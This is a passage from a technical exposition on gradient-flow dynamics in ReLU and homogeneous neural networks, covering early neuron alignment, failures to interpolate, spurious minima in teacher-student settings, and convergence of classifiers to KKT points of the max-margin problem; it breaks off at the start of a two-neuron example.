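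Maennel, Bousquet and Gelly described this early alignment in 2018 with a heuristic argument for infinitely small weights. Boursier and Flammarion proved it for small but finite α, assuming that A has no saddle points. After a time proportional to ln(1/α), all the weights are still small, but each neuron, apart from a small fraction of slow ones, either points almost exactly in a stationary direction of A or is off for every training input. How small α must be depends on the data but not on the width, so the result also holds for infinitely wide networks.

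### Three examples that two neurons can fit

Take the inputs −0.9, 0 and 0.9 with labels 1, 0.1 and 1. A second input coordinate, always equal to 1, gives each neuron a bias, so the input vectors are x_1 = (−0.9, 1), x_2 = (0, 1) and x_3 = (0.9, 1). Two neurons with output weight 1 and input weights (−1, 0.1) and (10/9, 0) fit these examples exactly. For an input z, they compute

max(0, 0.1 − z) + max(0, 10z/9),

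which equals 1, 0.1 and 1 at the three inputs. Gradient flow from a small initialization does not find this solution or any other perfect fit.

The first phase is early alignment. The three inputs have positive inner products with each other (0.19, 1 and 1), and all the labels are positive. For a neuron that is active on at least one input, D is therefore a positive combination of inputs and has a positive inner product with all three. Suppose such a neuron has a positive output weight and is off for x_k, so that u·x_k is at most zero. Its rate of change,

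D·x_k − (u·D)(u·x_k),

is then positive, so the neuron eventually switches on for x_k and stays on. Once it is active on all three inputs, D = (x_1 + 0.1 x_2 + x_3)/3 = (0, 0.7). The first component of w then stays at its tiny initial value while the second grows exponentially, which turns the neuron towards (0, 1). In that direction, it responds equally to every input.

Neurons that are inactive on all three inputs at initialization receive no gradient and never move. About a quarter of random initial directions produce such neurons. Neurons with a negative output weight a shrink, because w·D is never negative and so pushes a towards zero.

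In the second phase, the aligned neurons grow together and act as a single neuron, so the network computes nearly the same value b for every input. Once they are much larger than at initialization, a and ‖w‖ are almost equal, and

db/dt = 2b (0.7 − b).

This is the logistic growth equation, so b stays near zero until about time ln(1/α)/0.7 and then climbs quickly to 0.7, the average label. The least-squares line for the three points is flat, so 0.7 is also the best linear fit. Its errors are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.3, and the loss is (0.09 + 0.36 + 0.09)/6 = 0.09.

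Training ends there because no neuron that could lower the loss is left. Suppose one adds a neuron with a small output weight a and responses s_1, s_2 and s_3 to the three inputs. To first order, the loss changes by

−0.1 a (s_1 − 2s_2 + s_3).

The middle input lies halfway between the other two and the ReLU is convex, so the bracket is never negative. It is positive only if the neuron switches on or off between the two outer inputs. So only a neuron with a positive output weight and a kink in that range could lower the loss, but early alignment has turned all such neurons towards (0, 1). A neuron with a negative output weight and a kink there would raise the loss, so gradient flow shrinks it. In the third phase, the weights converge exponentially fast. Boursier and Flammarion prove this using a PL inequality in which the loss is measured from its value at the least-squares line rather than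 from zero.

Their theorem covers every width and every α below a threshold that depends only on the data. It also covers a range of similar datasets, with outer inputs near −1 and 1, labels slightly above 1 at both ends, and a small positive label in the middle, so the failure does not depend on exact data values. They also trained a network of 200,000 neurons on a dataset outside this range, with inputs −0.75, −0.5 and 0.125 and labels 1.1, 0.1 and 0.8. After two million steps of gradient descent, it again converged to the least-squares line.

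The endpoint may be a spurious local minimum or a saddle, depending on the initialization. If every neuron's output weight starts strictly larger than the length of its input weights, the endpoint is a local minimum. If the two start exactly equal, some neurons can shrink to zero. The endpoint is then a saddle, because turning such a neuron in a useful direction would lower the loss. The theorems that gradient descent avoids saddles do not rule this out, because they assume a smooth loss.

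### Why infinite width does not help

Chizat and Bach's theorem on infinitely wide networks does not rule out this outcome, because ReLU neurons violate its smoothness condition. The three-point example does meet the theorem's requirement that the initial neurons point in every direction.

In the example, a neuron with a positive output weight can be just barely active on x_1 while its neighbour, also with a positive output weight, is off for all three inputs. For the first neuron, D is x_1/3 however weak its response is, because the slope of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 at the kink. The first neuron moves away at once and its neighbour stays where it is, which leaves no neurons in the directions between them. With a smooth nonlinearity, D would decrease continuously to zero, so neighbouring neurons would move at nearly the same speed and no such gap could open. During early alignment, the ReLU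 neurons leave the directions that would lower the loss, and none ever returns to them.

Infinitely many training inputs can also restore the guarantee, because the jumps from individual inputs average out. Wojtowytsch proved in 2020 that a ReLU network in this case keeps neurons in every direction throughout training.

The failure also depends on the condition |a_j| ≥ ‖w_j‖. Without it, some output weights change sign during early alignment, the neurons still cover all directions, and training on the three examples reaches the global minimum. Very wide networks also fit the three examples if they use leaky ReLUs, which keep a small slope for negative inputs. The theorem then holds only if the threshold for α may shrink as the width grows. Boursier and Flammarion expect both remedies to fail on some other datasets.

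They believe the same failure occurs in classification but leave the question open. If alignment stopped a network from classifying every example correctly, margin theorems such as Lyu and Li's would not apply to it.

### The optimization threshold

Three examples in two dimensions are a small case of a more general situation, in which there are many more examples than input dimensions. Boursier and Flammarion (2025), in *Simplicity Bias and Optimization Threshold in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, studied data of the form

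y_i = x_i·β* + noise,

where β* is a fixed vector. The inputs are random, with a distribution symmetric about the origin and a covariance matrix close to the identity. No input may be too close to perpendicular to β*. The network has no bias terms but can still fit any labels if it is wide enough and no two inputs are proportional.

Again the early phase determines the outcome. With infinitely many examples, D is the average of y x, with inputs on which the neuron is inactive counted as zero. The noise averages out, leaving the term (x·β*) x, which has the same value at x and −x. Each neuron is active at only one of these two points, so D is half the average of this term over all inputs. Every neuron therefore has the same D, which equals half the covariance matrix times β* and is close to β*/2. Neurons with positive output weights turn towards D, and those with negative output weights turn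 the opposite way.

With n examples, D differs from this limit by order √(d ln n / n), uniformly over all directions. When n is large enough, the neurons still gather around two nearly opposite directions. The two groups are active on opposite halves of the data, and each group then fits its half by linear regression.

The theorem requires n to be at least of order d³ ln d, α to be at most of order 1/d, and output weights that start at least twice as large as the length of the input weights. With high probability, the network then converges to

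max(0, β_+·x) − max(0, −β_−·x),

where β_+ and β_− are the least-squares solutions on the two halves of the data. Both are close to β*, so the function is almost linear. The width plays no role, so even a network with far more neurons than examples does not interpolate. Boursier and Flammarion call the number of examples beyond which this happens the optimization threshold.

To see whether the threshold depends on the restrictive assumptions, they trained networks of 10,000 neurons from an ordinary Gaussian initialization. The inputs were Gaussian in five dimensions, so they could be perpendicular to β*, and the noise had variance 0.09. With small training sets, the networks interpolated and had a much larger test error than least squares. From about 3,000 examples on, the networks ended close to the least-squares solution, with a test error close to the noise variance. The share of neurons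 whose cosine similarity with the least-squares direction was below 0.9 in absolute value fell from 69% with 500 examples to 9% with 5,000. Those 9% fitted some individual points, which made the training loss slightly lower than that of least squares.

In ten dimensions, the networks stopped interpolating at around 10,000 examples and came close to the least-squares solution only at around 80,000. These numbers are about 3 and 27 times the five-dimensional threshold of 3,000, whereas d³ ln d grows by a factor of about 11 from five to ten dimensions. The experiments therefore confirm that the threshold rises steeply with the dimension but do not determine the exponent.

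In 2024, Qiao and colleagues proposed another explanation for why networks fail to interpolate the training data, which is that interpolating solutions are unstable, so gradient descent with large steps cannot settle at them. To test this, Boursier and Flammarion resumed training a network that had been trained on 8,000 examples and gradually lowered the step size from 0.01 to about 10⁻⁸. The training loss settled slightly above 0.0815, so the network had stopped because it reached a stationary point, not because its steps were too large.

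GeLU is a smooth alternative to ReLU that is common in language models. In theory, an infinitely wide GeLU network should interpolate its training data, but in experiments a network with 10,000 neurons failed to do so even with 500 examples. Training with Adam instead of stochastic gradient descent gave similar results. A guarantee at infinite width may therefore describe networks far wider than any in use.

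On this data, a network that misses the global minimum has lower test error than one that reaches it. The expected test error of least squares exceeds the noise variance by an amount of order d/n, which vanishes as n grows. An interpolating network fits the label noise, and in a fixed dimension its excess error does not vanish and can grow. Practitioners often stop training early to avoid fitting noise, but here training can continue indefinitely without harm.

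The benefit depends on the target being simple enough that what the network fails to fit is noise. In the earlier paper, Boursier and Flammarion trained a very wide network on 40 noiseless examples labelled by an eight-neuron network. Training ended at a function that five neurons could compute, which missed two small bumps in the target. In the three-point example, the network also fails to fit the dip in the middle, whether or not the dip is noise.

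Alignment is much less of a problem when there are many more dimensions than examples. For n orthogonal inputs, the function A has on the order of 2ⁿ stationary directions, so neurons remain spread out after the early phase. Lai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent*, studied networks of one or two ReLU neurons on random inputs whose dimension d is at least a constant times n². In this setting, gradient descent with small finite steps reaches a global minimum. When the inputs vary equally in all directions, the distance between this minimum and the global minimum with the smallest norm is of order √(n/d). That distance shrinks as d grows, but for labels of size about 1, the smallest norm is also of order √(n/d). So even on such favourable data, reaching a global minimum of the loss does not mean reaching the one with the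 smallest norm.

### Teacher and student networks

In a teacher-student problem, a fixed network, the teacher, produces the labels, and another network of the same type, the student, is trained to reproduce them. The loss is the average squared difference between their outputs over all possible inputs, usually with a Gaussian distribution, so a failure to reach the global minimum cannot be a side effect of a finite training set. If the student has at least as many neurons as the teacher, the global minimum is zero by construction.

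For ReLU neurons and Gaussian inputs, this loss has an exact formula. The average product of the outputs of two neurons with weight vectors u and v at angle φ is

‖u‖ ‖v‖ ((π − φ) cos φ + sin φ)/(2π),

so the loss depends only on the lengths of the weight vectors and the angles between them.

In 2018, Safran and Shamir used the formula to prove that spurious local minima exist for teachers with six or more perpendicular neurons. They found candidate points by running gradient descent until it seemed stuck. Let g be the length of the gradient at such a point, and suppose the loss curves upward by at least μ in every direction within distance r. Then the loss on the sphere of radius r around the point is higher than at the centre by at least μr²/2 − gr. If r is larger than 2g/μ, this difference is positive, so a local minimum must lie inside the sphere. They verified the required bounds by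 computer.

In *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026) worked out what such minima look like and how often training ends in them. They rewrote gradient flow as a closed system of equations for the inner products among student neurons and between student and teacher neurons. The equations do not depend on the input dimension, and every stationary point of the loss solves them.

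The local minima fall into families according to how many student neurons point away from their teacher neuron. An anti-aligned neuron responds to the wrong half of the inputs. The other student neurons adjust to offset its error, which cancels the gradient that would otherwise turn it around. Huang and colleagues solved the equations for each family by assuming that neurons in the same role are interchangeable. The solutions predict the loss levels at which simulated training stops, but there may be other minima that don't satisfy the assumption.

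They ran 10,000 random starts for a teacher with 17 perpendicular neurons. The table gives the share of runs that ended in each family.

| Anti-aligned neurons | 17 student neurons | 18 student neurons | 19 student neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (global minimum) | 13.09% | 59.29% | 99.63% |
| 1 | 27.52% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 29.05% | 2.10% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 18.94% | 10.83% | 0.31% |
| 4 | 7.55% | 8.99% | 0% |

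A student network the same size as the teacher usually fails to reach the global minimum, while one with two extra neurons almost always succeeds. Success rates were lower in another batch of runs in the same paper, at 64% for 18 neurons and 78% for 19, so the exact benefit of the second extra neuron is uncertain. Adding one neuron eliminates the minima with a single anti-aligned neuron, but there are still some with two or more. These are new configurations that use the extra neuron, not the old minima with an idle neuron added.

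These results carry over to stochastic gradient descent that uses a fresh example at every step, if the step size goes to zero as the dimension grows. The algorithm then follows gradient flow and gets stuck in the same minima.

Such traps do not appear when the teacher has only two neurons, at least if the angle between them is at most 90°. In *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) classified every stationary point for a student with two nonzero neurons and found only global minima and saddles. Gradient flow reaches a global minimum from all starting points except a set of zero volume.

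From a small initialization, training begins much as in the three-point example. Both student neurons turn towards the direction halfway between the two teacher neurons and grow until they reach a saddle. For perpendicular teacher neurons, the loss there is about 0.09, compared with 0.66 for a student with zero weights. Then the two neurons separate, each towards its own teacher neuron. Nothing separates the aligned neurons in the three-point example, because they all have the same activation pattern and therefore the same D. With Gaussian inputs, two neurons that differ even slightly are active on different inputs, so the forces on them differ, and near the saddle this pushes them apart exponentially fast. Li and colleagues proved that, under some conditions on the starting weights, the time to escape the saddle grows only logarithmically with the input dimension.

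However, adding neurons does not always remove spurious minima. Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues (*Removing Spurious Minima for Planar Features by Skip Connections*, 2026) constructed a teacher with three unit-length neurons in two dimensions, pointing at 0°, 150° and 240°. With this teacher, the loss has a spurious local minimum for every student width of three or more. The team verified the main theorems in Lean, a proof-checking language, and used AI extensively to find the proofs.

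The construction starts with a spurious minimum for three student neurons, found by a method similar to Safran and Shamir's. It then splits one neuron into several copies that point in the same direction and whose outputs sum to the original. Whether this remains a minimum depends on Chizat and Bach's function G, whose value and gradient are both zero in the direction of every student neuron. If G curves upward around the split neuron's direction, the loss rises as soon as the copies move apart. G does so for one of the three neurons, so that neuron can be split into any number of copies and the result is still a minimum.

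Chizat and Bach's theorem does not rule out such minima, because the student has no neurons in the directions where G is negative. A wide random initialization would have neurons there. Zimmermann and colleagues prove that the minima exist but do not estimate how often training ends in one.

They also found that many of the extra neurons in wide students are redundant. In two dimensions, at any stationary point where all the student's output weights are positive, the student's neurons have at most twice as many directions as the teacher has neurons. With a three-neuron teacher, that is at most six directions, even if the student has a million neurons.

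A small change to the architecture removes these minima. Zimmermann and colleagues added a skip connection, a trainable linear function of the input that goes directly to the output. It helps because

max(0, z) = |z|/2 + z/2.

Since ReLU(z) = z/2 + |z|/2, the z/2 terms add up to a linear function, which the skip connection can match exactly. The remaining network has the nonlinearity |z|/2, which gives the same output for a weight vector w and its opposite −w. An anti-aligned neuron, of the kind responsible for Huang and colleagues' minima, then causes no error because the skip connection makes up the linear difference.

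Zimmermann and colleagues proved that with a skip connection, every local minimum with non-negative student output weights has zero loss, provided the student is at least as wide as the teacher. The proof requires the teacher's output weights to be positive and its neurons to lie in a single plane. They conjecture that the planar condition is unnecessary, but the proof relies on the order of directions around a circle, and they know of no replacement in higher dimensions. The theorem also does not guarantee that gradient descent converges to one of these minima.

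## Homogeneous classifiers: convergence in direction to a KKT point

Once a homogeneous network trained by gradient flow classifies every training example correctly, its weights grow without limit and their direction converges to that of a KKT point of the max-margin problem. Lyu and Li proved a general theorem about this direction, and Ji and Telgarsky (2020) sharpened it in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*.

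### What the theorem assumes

Write q_i(θ) = y_i Φ(θ; x_i) for the label times the output on example i. The theorem makes four assumptions.

- **Homogeneity.** The network is homogeneous of some order L, which excludes skip connections and most bias terms. Biases in the first layer are harmless, because they amount to an extra input coordinate that always equals 1.
- **An exponential tail.** The loss is the exponential loss, the logistic loss or another loss that falls off in a similar way. A version for more than two classes covers the cross-entropy loss.
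- **Regularity.** Near any weights, the output changes by at most a constant times the change in the weights, and the chain rule of calculus holds along the training path even though the path may cross kinks. Almost every architecture in use meets this condition.
- **Separability.** At some time t₀ the training loss is below ℓ(0), the loss of a single example with output zero. The threshold is 1 for the exponential loss and ln 2 for the logistic loss.

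There is no condition on the width, the scale of the initialization or the distribution of the data.

The most important assumption is separability, which requires the total loss to be below ℓ(0) at some time t₀. Every example's loss is positive, so each one must also be below ℓ(0), which makes every q_i positive. The network therefore already classifies the whole training set correctly at time t₀. The assumption is somewhat stronger than correct classification. Ten examples with q_i = 1 are all classified correctly, but their total logistic loss is about 3.1, well above ℓ(0) = ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

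The theorem thus assumes that the network already fits the training data and describes only what happens afterwards. For very wide networks, results like that of Allen-Zhu and colleagues can justify this assumption, but there is no such general result for ordinary widths. Work on the earlier phase covers only parts of it. For example, Kumar and Haupt (2025) follow smooth networks from a small initialization to the first saddle after the origin in *Towards Understanding Gradient Flow Dynamics of Homogeneous Neural Networks Beyond the Origin*.

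### Why the smoothed margin never falls

The normalized margin γ, the smallest q_i divided by ‖θ‖^L, can go down during training. Gradient flow responds to all the examples, each with weight e^(−q_i) under the exponential loss, so it may briefly sacrifice the worst example to improve several others that are nearly as bad. Lyu and Li therefore track a smoothed version,

γ̃ = ln(1/ℒ) / ‖θ‖^L.

The numerator is a soft minimum of the q_i. For two examples with q = 5 and q = 6 it is about 4.69. In general it lies between the smallest q_i minus ln n and the smallest q_i itself, so

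γ − (ln n)/‖θ‖^L ≤ γ̃ ≤ γ,

and the two margins converge to each other as the weights grow. They can be far apart for a long time. With 60,000 examples and a loss of one in a million, these bounds still allow γ̃ to be only 56% of γ.

The proof that γ̃ never falls rests on Euler's identity for homogeneous functions. Differentiating q_i(cθ) = c^L q_i(θ) with respect to c and setting c = 1 gives

θ · ∇q_i(θ) = L q_i(θ).

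Under gradient flow with the exponential loss, the weights move with velocity e^(−q_1)∇q_1 + … + e^(−q_n)∇q_n. Split this velocity into a radial part, along θ, which changes only the length of the weights, and a tangential part, at right angles to θ, which changes only their direction. Let v and u be the two speeds. By Euler's identity,

v = L S/‖θ‖, where S = e^(−q_1) q_1 + … + e^(−q_n) q_n.

Each e^(−q_i) is at most ℒ, so each q_i is at least ln(1/ℒ), and therefore S ≥ ℒ ln(1/ℒ). By the separability assumption, ℒ is below 1, so this bound is positive and the norm of the weights increases at every moment after t₀.

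The loss falls at a rate equal to the squared speed, v² + u². The logarithm of γ̃ is ln ln(1/ℒ) − L ln‖θ‖, so it changes at the rate

(v² + u²)/(ℒ ln(1/ℒ)) − L v/‖θ‖.

Replacing ℒ ln(1/ℒ) by the larger number S can only make the first term smaller, so the rate is at least

v²/S + u²/S − L v/‖θ‖.

Since v = L S/‖θ‖, the first and last terms cancel, leaving u²/S, which is never negative. The smoothed margin therefore never decreases, and it strictly increases whenever the weights change direction.

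The loss goes to zero, and the proof uses the same quantities. Since γ̃ stays at or above its value at t₀, the norm ‖θ‖^L is at most ln(1/ℒ)/γ̃(t₀), which keeps v from becoming too small. The loss therefore falls at a rate greater than a fixed positive multiple of ℒ², so it converges to zero. No finite weights have zero loss, so the weights grow without limit.

### From the rising margin to a KKT point

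Let ω be the angle between the weights and their velocity, so that tan ω = u/v. In these terms the bound on the smoothed margin becomes

d ln γ̃ ≥ L tan²ω · d ln‖θ‖.

The smoothed margin cannot exceed the largest normalized margin that any weights attain, so ln γ̃ can rise by only a finite amount, while ln‖θ‖ grows without limit. The average of tan²ω over the growth of ln‖θ‖ must therefore go to zero, so there are arbitrarily late times in training when the velocity points almost exactly along the weights.

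At such a moment the weights nearly satisfy the KKT conditions. The velocity is a sum of the gradients ∇q_i with positive coefficients, so if it is parallel to θ, then θ = λ_1∇q_1 + … + λ_n∇q_n up to a scaling factor. The KKT conditions also require the coefficient of any example strictly beyond the margin to be zero. As in the linear case, this coefficient becomes negligible because the gap between the example's q_i and the smallest one grows like ‖θ‖^L.

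Lyu and Li make this precise with approximate KKT points. Weights that satisfy the constraints form an (ε, δ)-KKT point if there are non-negative multipliers such that

- ‖θ − λ_1∇q_1 − … − λ_n∇q_n‖ ≤ ε, and
- λ_i (q_i − 1) ≤ δ for every i.

Rescaling the current weights so that the smallest q_i is 1 gives an (ε, δ)-KKT point, with ε proportional to √(1 − cos ω) and δ proportional to 1/ln(1/ℒ).

To pass from these moments to the limit, suppose that θ/‖θ‖ keeps returning arbitrarily close to some fixed direction. After a late moment when it is close, it can turn only a little while ln‖θ‖ grows by a small amount, because its speed is at most a constant times the growth rate of ln‖θ‖. If the moment is late enough, γ̃ can rise only slightly more, so ω must be small somewhere during that growth. Repeating this at later moments, with smaller growth each time, gives a sequence of approximate KKT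 points that converges to the chosen direction while ε and δ go to zero.

By a known optimization theorem, the limit is then an exact KKT point, provided that some single direction increases q_i for every example with q_i = 1. The vector θ is such a direction because, by Euler's identity, θ · ∇q_i = L for each of these examples.

The argument also shows that gradient flow passes through an (ε, δ)-KKT point by the time ln‖θ‖ reaches a constant times ln(1/δ) plus a constant times 1/ε². The resulting bound on training time is extremely weak, because the norm may have to become exponentially large in 1/ε², and the time needed to reach a given norm is itself exponential in ‖θ‖^L.

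### Whether the direction settles

The argument so far concerns limit points, the directions to which training returns arbitrarily closely. There may be many of them. Lyu and Li constructed an example with three parameters and an infinitely differentiable homogeneous output in which the direction of the weights does not converge. The margin, viewed as a function of the direction, has a spiral ridge that winds infinitely often around a circle. From suitable starting points, gradient flow follows the ridge upward forever. Every point of the circle is a limit point, and each has the direction of a KKT point.

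Ji and Telgarsky showed that this cannot happen with networks built from standard parts. They assume that the output is definable in an o-minimal structure, which roughly means that it belongs to a class of functions that cannot oscillate infinitely often. The class contains polynomials, the exponential and everything obtained from them by sums, products, compositions, maxima and inverses. It therefore covers ReLU, convolutional and max-pooling layers together with the logistic loss, but not the spiral ridge.

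For such networks they prove that the curve traced out by θ/‖θ‖ has finite length, and a curve of finite length must converge. The tool is a relative of the Polyak-Łojasiewicz inequality. For wide networks with the square loss, that inequality limits how far the weights can travel in terms of the square root of the remaining loss. Here a Kurdyka-Łojasiewicz inequality limits how far the direction can still turn in terms of the remaining rise in γ̃. If γ̃ has a limit γ̃_∞, then from any late enough time t₁ onwards the remaining length is at most

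c Ψ(γ̃_∞ − γ̃(t₁)),

where c is a constant and Ψ is some increasing function with Ψ(0) = 0. The square root has given way to a function that the proof does not identify. So the theorem gives no speed, and Ji and Telgarsky list rates of convergence among the open problems.

When the direction converges, the normalized margin of every training example also converges, as does the classifier's answer on every input not exactly on the limiting decision boundary. This matters because the classifier can change a good deal after it first classifies every training example correctly. In one demonstration, a network with 10,000 hidden neurons separated a small two-dimensional dataset, and its decision boundary then kept moving for a long time before it stabilized.

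They also trained two image classifiers on CIFAR-10 far past perfect accuracy. One was a version of AlexNet without biases, which is homogeneous with L = 5, and the other was a standard DenseNet, whose skip connections and biases violate the theorem's assumptions. In both, the normalized margins of the individual images appeared to settle. Both runs used stochastic gradient descent, which the theorem does not cover either, so the results suggest that the phenomenon also occurs outside the cases the theorem covers.

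Their second theorem concerns smoother networks, such as those with squared ReLU neurons. It shows that the angle ω converges to zero, whereas Lyu and Li's argument guarantees only that ω keeps returning near zero. For a two-layer squared ReLU network, it follows that training ends with the neurons' total squared length divided among them in the way that gives the largest margin possible for their limiting directions. The theorem does not guarantee that these directions are good, and the margin is poor if they are poor.

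### Why the proof stops at first-order conditions

The proof uses only one fact about the shape of the normalized margin, that it rises as long as the direction of the parameter vector is changing. The direction stops changing wherever the loss gradient is parallel to the parameter vector. This happens at the global maximum of the normalized margin, but also at lower local maxima and at saddles.

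Gradient flow can converge to a direction that does not maximize the normalized margin, even for a max-pooling unit with two weights. Suppose the unit outputs max(a x_1, b x_2) and is trained on the single input (1, 2) with label +1, so that q = max(a, 2b). The largest normalized margin is 2, reached when a = 0 and b > 0. If gradient flow starts at a = 1 and b = 0.4, a is larger than 2b, so q = a and the gradient with respect to b is zero. Then a grows like ln t while b stays at 0.4, and the direction converges to (1, 0), where the normalized margin is 1.

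All the theorem's assumptions hold here. The unit is homogeneous with L = 1, and the exponential loss at the start is e^(−1) ≈ 0.37. The endpoint (1, 0) satisfies the KKT conditions with multiplier 1 and is a local maximum of the normalized margin. The same happens whenever a is positive and larger than 2b, which is true of about a third of all starting directions.

Lyu and Li note that it is easy to construct examples where gradient descent does not reach a globally optimal margin, since it is a first-order method. They call convergence to KKT points "perhaps the best we can hope for" without further assumptions on the network, and leave open whether structural assumptions could guarantee local or global optimality. Vardi, Shamir and Srebro later proved that local optimality is not guaranteed in general, even for a ReLU network with two neurons.

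A corollary in the same paper sounds stronger than the theorem. Let θ* be the KKT point and let g_i be the gradient ∇q_i at θ*, held fixed. Consider the linear max-margin problem

minimize ½‖θ‖² subject to θ · g_i ≥ 1 for every i.

The exact global solution of the linear problem is θ*/L. By Euler's identity, (θ*/L) · g_i = q_i(θ*), which is at least 1 and equals 1 exactly when example i is on the margin. With the multipliers of θ* divided by L, θ*/L therefore satisfies all the problem's KKT conditions, which are sufficient for global optimality because the problem is convex. In this sense, trained homogeneous classifiers are exact max-margin classifiers for their own tangent kernel, evaluated at the end of training.

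The linear problem depends on its own solution θ*, because the gradients g_i are computed there. Each KKT point therefore has its own linear problem, for which it is optimal. In the max-pooling example, the gradient at (1, 0) is (1, 0), so the linearized model doesn't depend on b, and putting all the weight in a is optimal. At the better point, where all the weight is in b, the gradient is (0, 2), so the linearized model doesn't depend on a. The corollary holds at both points. In the lazy regime, by contrast, the kernel is practically fixed before training starts, so all candidate solutions are compared on the same linear problem.

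### How fast the loss falls and the weights grow

For the exponential and logistic losses, Lyu and Li also determined the rates up to constant factors:

- ℒ shrinks like 1/(t (ln t)^(2 − 2/L)), and
- ‖θ‖ grows like (ln t)^(1/L).

With L = 1 these are the rates of the linear classifier, 1/t for the loss and ln t for the norm. A deeper network reduces its loss slightly faster, but its weights grow much more slowly. With L = 2 the norm grows like the square root of ln t, so doubling it means raising t to the fourth power. A network that reached some norm after a thousand units of training time would need a trillion to double it. With L = 5, doubling the norm means raising t to the 32nd power.

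The output scales with ‖θ‖^L, which grows like ln t at every depth, so the difference between γ̃ and γ shrinks only like (ln n)/ln t.

In 2019 Lyu and Li tested this in practice on the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits. They trained a four-layer convolutional network by stochastic gradient descent, once with all its biases and once with biases only in the first layer, and measured the normalized margin, which is the margin divided by the product of the layers' norms. With a constant step size of 0.01, the networks fitted the training set after about 100 epochs (passes through the data). The normalized margin then kept increasing, but after 10,000 epochs it had reached only about 1.8 × 10⁻⁴.

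They then let the step size grow as the loss shrank, to compensate for the vanishing gradient. The loss fell below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰ after 9,000 epochs, and the normalized margin reached about 1.2 × 10⁻³ after 10,000, more than six times as much. The margin also increased in the network with biases in every layer, although the theorem does not cover it. Nobody knows the largest margin such a network can have, so the experiment confirms that the margin rises but does not show how close training came to the maximum. A larger margin changed accuracy on new images only slightly, but it made the networks more resistant to small perturbations of the input.

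### Stochastic steps on ReLU networks

None of these theorems covers ReLU networks as people train them. Lyu and Li extended their result from gradient flow to gradient descent, but only for networks whose output is twice differentiable, which excludes ReLU. Their proof needs a guarantee that the loss falls at every step, and the kinks in ReLU remove that guarantee. They also did not cover steps computed from random batches of examples.

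Schechtman and Schreuder (2025), in *The late-stage training dynamics of (stochastic) subgradient descent on homogeneous neural networks*, handle both complications. They prove four results for stochastic subgradient descent with a constant step size on homogeneous networks that may have kinks, under the exponential or logistic loss. The loss goes to zero, ‖θ‖^L grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps, the normalized margin converges to a positive limit, and the distance between the direction of the weights and the set of KKT directions goes to zero.

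The proof tracks the direction θ/‖θ‖ itself rather than a smoothed margin. Each training step moves this direction slightly, partly uphill on the normalized margin and partly at random with mean zero. The size of the move is roughly the step size times the current loss times ‖θ‖^(L−2). The loss shrinks during training, so the moves shrink too, at least as fast as some negative power of the number of steps. Their sum is still infinite, so the direction cannot get stuck early. Decreasing moves with an infinite sum are the classical way to make a noisy method converge. Here they arise without lowering the step size, which is why the theorem allows a constant step size of any value.

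In exchange, the theorem needs a stronger assumption. For gradient flow, the loss only has to fall below the threshold once, because γ̃ never decreases afterwards and the network can never misclassify a training example again. A random step across a kink may undo earlier progress, so Schechtman and Schreuder assume that the normalized margin stays above some positive number from some step onwards. They call this a stability assumption and note that stability is notoriously hard to prove for stochastic, non-smooth methods. The theorem does not apply if a large step size keeps making the network misclassify training examples again.

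The conclusion is also a little weaker than for gradient flow. The direction is proved to approach the set of KKT directions, but not to converge to one of them. At kinks, the software that computes gradients picks a slope by a fixed convention, and the result need not belong to the Clarke subdifferential that appears in the KKT conditions. In that case, any limit direction satisfies a weaker version of the conditions, with the Clarke subdifferential replaced by the larger set of slopes that the software can return.

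### A network that converges to the best answer, slowly

A KKT point may be the best possible solution, and training may still take impractically long to approach it. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, proved this for a ReLU network with two neurons and a one-dimensional input,

Φ(θ; x) = max(0, w_1 x + b_1) − max(0, w_2 x + b_2),

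trained on the inputs −1 and 1 with labels −1 and +1. Only the four parameters in the formula are trainable, so the network is homogeneous with L = 1.

They measure the robustness margin, the smallest distance a training input must move to change the network's answer. Unlike the normalized margin, it depends only on the function the network computes. Its largest possible value is 1, reached when the decision boundary is at 0, halfway between the two inputs.

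If the loss, here averaged over the two examples, falls below 0.5, the max-margin problem has only one relevant KKT direction, w_1 = b_1 = b_2 = 0.5 and w_2 = −0.5, which places the boundary exactly at 0. Gradient flow therefore converges to an optimal classifier. For gradient descent with a fixed step size of at most 0.5, Smorodinsky and colleagues proved that the robustness margin also converges to 1. They also proved that, for almost every starting point, the shortfall after t steps is of exact order 1/ln t, so halving it requires roughly squaring the number of steps.

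The mechanism is simple enough to follow by hand. Late in training, the first neuron is active only on the input 1 and the second only on −1. Each step then raises w_1 and b_1 by the same amount, so w_1 − b_1 no longer changes. Likewise b_2 rises by as much as w_2 falls, so w_2 + b_2 stays constant. The decision boundary lies at

x* = (b_2 − b_1)/(w_1 − w_2).

The two neurons eventually respond equally strongly to their own inputs, and from then on b_2 − b_1 stays close to a constant that depends on the starting weights. Unless that constant is zero, x* goes to zero only because its denominator grows, like ln t. Slow growth of the weights alone would not imply this slow convergence, since the biases could have moved the boundary to the right place quickly.

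If both biases start at zero and the weights have the right signs, the boundary begins exactly at 0. Training then makes it worse. With unequal starting weights, the early steps push the boundary away from the optimum, and the long recovery follows. For w_1 between 2.7 and 3, w_2 between −0.5 and 0, and a step size η of at most 0.3, they prove that after 7/η steps or more

x* ≥ 1/(25 + 5 ln(1 + 4ηt)).

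With η = 0.3 the bound is about 0.0105 after a million steps and 0.0077 after a billion.

An error of one per cent is small, but it is a lower bound, and typical cases can be worse. Smorodinsky and colleagues also ran gradient descent from 10,000 random starts with zero biases and a step size of 0.05. In about one in ten of the runs that fitted the data, the limiting value of b_2 − b_1 had an absolute value of at least 1. When the absolute value is 1, the boundary is still off by roughly 0.08 after a million steps. Reducing the error to 0.01 requires the denominator to reach 100, which would take more than 10⁴⁰ steps.

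They expect larger networks to be no faster, because a pair of neurons like this one can occur inside them, but they have not proved it. The same experiment also shows how much the separability assumption leaves out, since only 2,368 of the 10,000 runs reached a small training loss. In the others, at least one weight started with the wrong sign, the network did not learn to classify both examples, and so the theorem about KKT points did not apply.

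## Two ReLU neurons and two data points: a KKT point that is not a local optimum

To show that training can end at a KKT point that is not even a local optimum of the max-margin problem, Vardi and colleagues used an example small enough to follow by hand. The network has two ReLU neurons,

Φ(θ; x) = a_1 max(0, w_1·x) + a_2 max(0, w_2·x),

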